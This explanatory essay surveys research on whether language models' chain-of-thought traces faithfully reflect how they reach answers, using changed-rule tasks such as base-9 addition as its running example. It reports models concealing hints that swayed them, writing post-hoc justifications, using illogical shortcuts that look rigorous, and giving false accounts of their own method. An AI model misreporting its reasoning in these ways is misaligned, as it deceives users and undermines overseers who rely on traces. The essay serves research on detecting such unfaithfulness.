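DeepSeek's conventional model, V3, acknowledged the professor 7% of the time. For a fifth hint, in which the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", every model's acknowledgment rate was close to zero.

These rates may be slightly too low, because some of the unacknowledged switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. Models switched answers 1% to 5% of the time for no apparent reason, and the hints usually caused reasoning models to switch only 10% to 30% of the time.

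The reasoning models clearly disclosed hints more often than the conventional ones, but the type of hint mattered about as much as the type of model. R1 disclosed the influence 59% of the time when it was an expert's opinion, but only 6% when it was a wrong answer in R1's own earlier reply. A trace can discuss an expert's opinion as evidence because it is a respectable reason for changing an answer, which a habit of adding in decimal is not.

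Chua and Evans suggest that training partly explains the difference between the two types of model. R1's training mostly rewarded right answers, whatever the trace contained, while conventional models often learn from a reward model that scores the whole response. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for such a reward model, it preferred responses that left out the hint.

However, Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace isn't necessarily unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint. They recommend combining tests for hint mentions with others, including deliberately corrupting the trace. Their caution also applies to silent reversion, since how a trace carries digits can reveal the use of base 10 even if the trace never mentions it.

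### An influence that is not in the prompt

A default rule comes from training, so the prompt has no text about it that a model could quote in its trace. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) studied influences of this kind in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* by asking models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument for each answer.

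The researchers attribute this to a built-in leaning towards yes or no, which the models then justify with arguments. The rate was as high as 13% for models in commercial use, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. Those low rates are encouraging but may not carry over to changed rules. A leaning towards "yes" is probably a weak influence, and familiar rules may be a stronger one, since the 2023 models got most base-9 sums wrong.

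Arcuschin and colleagues also found what they call unfaithful illogical shortcuts. On hard mathematics problems, models sometimes used subtly illogical steps that made a speculative answer look rigorously proved. These shortcuts resemble silent reversions because the faulty step appears in the trace as if it were valid. But the model has skipped part of an argument rather than replaced a stated rule with a familiar one, so checking the trace for a change of rule would not find the shortcut.

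### Does the answer follow the steps?

If a trace contains a default-rule step, it matters whether the answer depends on that step. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested this kind of dependence by inserting flawed reasoning into the traces of twelve open models. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but faulty argument for each of 7,186 problems in seven subjects. The researchers placed each argument at the start of the tested model's thinking, as if that model had written it, and let the model continue. They scored only cases where the inserted argument supported a different answer from the model's own.

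They counted a model as faithful on a problem if

χ(o) = 1, χ(o′) = 1 and κ(o, o′) = 1,

where o is the normal output and o′ is the output after the insertion. χ is 1 if the reasoning and answer support the same conclusion throughout, or if the text explicitly identifies the reason for any change. κ is 1 if the insertion changed the conclusion of either the model's later reasoning or its answer.

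By this measure, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. The share of faithful outputs was lowest for writing code (24%) and mathematics (28%), and highest for legal questions (70%). Most of the failures were inconsistencies after the insertion. Han and colleagues call some of them "silent corrections", in which the model drops the flawed argument and gives a different answer without comment. An example in base 9 would be a trace with 1 in the units column and a final answer of 62. GPT-4 showed the same pattern on ciphers, where it often gave the right answer after writing wrong letters.

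If a model reads the inserted argument, points out the error and returns to its original answer, the formula counts the output as unfaithful, even though a reader can see exactly what happened. This is because κ is 0 when neither the conclusion of the reasoning nor the answer has changed. The researchers report that failures of κ were less common than breaks in consistency, so such cases can explain only part of the 49.7%.

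An answer can also follow the trace too closely. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) gave a model a passage, stored the trace it wrote, and then replaced the passage with one that supported a different answer. In one example, the trace was based on an edited passage that gave the wrong birthplace for the comedian Jimmy Fallon, and the model was then given the original passage to answer from.

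They obtained the answer in two ways. In the first, they inserted the stored trace as the model's own thinking, ended the thinking there and had the model answer at once. In the second, they sent a new request containing the question, the old trace and the current passage, in that order. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the current passage, on two sets of questions.

| Model | HotpotQA, same thinking | HotpotQA, new request | MuSiQue, same thinking | MuSiQue, new request |
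|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0 | 78.0 | 11.8 | 62.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13.6 | 74.2 | 9.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1 | 60.1 | 10.7 | 40.7 |

When the models answered from their own thinking, they mostly repeated the outdated conclusion. Part of the difference comes from the order of the text. For Gemma and Qwen, putting the passage before the trace in the new request removed 60% to 91% of the advantage over the first method.

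An instruction to check the trace against the passage did not help Qwen3-14B, which followed the passage in 12.9% of cases with the instruction and 14.1% without it. Making the model reason again from the current passage raised the figure to 86.6%.

This seems to conflict with the silent corrections in *RFEval*, but the two experiments differed in whether the model could keep reasoning. Han and colleagues let it continue after the flawed argument, so it could recover. In the first method of Li and colleagues, it had to answer immediately. Together the results suggest that a model that has written default-rule steps may still correct itself if it keeps reasoning, but is unlikely to do so in the final line. They also suggest that a user who suspects a reversion should have the model restart the sum rather than check its work. Both suggestions still need testing on changed rules, since the passages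 of Li and colleagues contained facts and the models were fairly small.

### Mistake or misreport?

The earlier invented trace, which begins "In base 9, 5 + 6 = 11, so I write 1 and carry 1" and ends with 61, could show a genuine mistake, in which the model adds in decimal out of habit, writes the wrong digit, and therefore gets the wrong answer.

It could also be a misreport of the rule. In that case, 61 was already the model's answer before it wrote any steps, and the steps only lead up to that answer under the label the prompt asked for. Neither reading requires the model to intend anything.

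A program that checks each step would reject this trace whether it accurately records the model's mistake or misreports how the model reached its answer. If the record is accurate, the checker has found the cause, and correcting the digit should correct the answer. If it is a misreport, the wrong answer has another cause, and the model could reach 61 next time through a different faulty step, or through correct steps followed by an answer that doesn't match them. Training a model to write cleaner steps might then hide the reversions without reducing them.

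*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two types of unfaithful traces. In post-hoc reasoning, the steps justify an answer that was already fixed. In a spurious chain, the steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. Misreports are a form of post-hoc reasoning. An honest mistake fits neither type, because the faulty step produces the answer.

Both readings have some support. The PLSemanticsBench scores suggest that models calculated with the symbols' usual meanings, whereas the models in the multiplication study by Hong and colleagues apparently recalled many of their answers. A model is more likely to know the answer to a short sum in advance, so misreports are more plausible for 25 + 36 than for an 800-line program.

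### Tests that could decide

The simplest test is to ask the model which rule it applied, but the answer would probably reveal little. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 in one way, then described the schoolbook method when asked how it had done so. Hao and colleagues tested such explanations on a larger scale by asking three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserting into their thinking a reason to leave out an obvious item. One reason for omitting Einstein was that pseudoscientific groups had exploited his name. An extreme version declared a hatred of humans.

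Without the insertion, the expected item appeared in over 99% of the lists. With it, the item appeared in between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason. The researchers then asked why the item was missing. These are the percentages of replies that gave the inserted reason:

| Model | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9 | 70.9 |
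| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The paper is unclear about whether only models that had left the item out were asked the question. One passage restricts it to those cases, but another describes it as a follow-up to all 30,000 altered responses. If the second passage is right, R1 could have scored at most about 56% for plausible reasons, because it had kept the item in the other 44% of its lists. Even so, many of the explanations were plainly wrong. A model that has reverted might likewise reply "base 9" whether its trace was a mistake or a misreport, so only the reply "base 10" would be very informative.

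Editing a step gives better evidence. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) sets out the logic for a problem e₁, a written step e₂ and an answer e₃. When the model answers, it can see both the problem and the step, so its answer is some function f̂₂(e₁, e₂). The paper defines two extremes:

- Stepwise reasoning: f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f₂(e₂), so the answer depends only on the written step.
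- Skip-step reasoning: f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f(e₁), so the answer depends only on the problem.

When a written step and the final answer agree, the trace can't show whether the answer follows the step or the problem. Editing the step, for example from "write 1" to "write 2", makes the step and the problem imply different answers, so the model's new answer shows which one it follows.

The effect of corrupting a reasoning step depends on which step is chosen. In an experiment on commonsense questions, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that corrupting the final step, which contained the answer, cut accuracy from 82% to 29%, while corrupting the step before it had no measurable effect. A researcher who edited only the last line of a base-9 trace might therefore learn that the model copies that line, but learn nothing about the columns above it.

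Editing also leaves open where the faulty digit came from. The model might have written 1 because it was already heading for 61, and then read the answer off the digits. Resampling can help here. We cut the trace just before the first digit and let the model continue many times, so that all the steps are its own. Suppose that it writes 1 in 60 of 100 continuations and 2 in the other 40. With these invented numbers, the two readings predict different answers:

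| First digit written | Continuations | Answer if the digit decides | Answer if 61 was already fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 61 | 61 |
| 2 | 40 | 62 | 61 |

If nearly every continuation contains a 1, the test is inconclusive, because the digit may come from a strong decimal habit at that step or from an answer fixed in advance.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* measures faithfulness by how well a second model can use the trace to predict the first model's answer to an altered question. The training rewards traces that lead to correct predictions. When the change involved hints, training raised a combined measure of correct detections and false alarms by 35 points. With more general changes to the question, it raised accuracy by only about two points. The gains from training on hints in favour of an answer did not carry over to hints against one.

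In a silent reversion, the second model could read the trace for 25 + 36 and predict the first model's answer to 26 + 37 in base 9. It would predict 64 if it relied on the label, and 63 if it relied on the steps, which carry at ten. Comparing both predictions with the first model's answers over many sums would show whether the steps are a better guide than the label. If the answers matched neither prediction, the trace would be a poor guide to what the first model does.

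Researchers need labeled traces before they can run any of these tests. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) labels each trace by whether it reports following, ignoring or resisting a cue, or doesn't mention the cue, and compares that label with the cue's measured effect on the choice. Researchers could adapt this scheme to changed-rule tasks by replacing the cue with the stated rule. A trace that reports following base 9 but ends in the decimal answer would then be a candidate for silent reversion, and one that reports ignoring base 9 would be an announced override.
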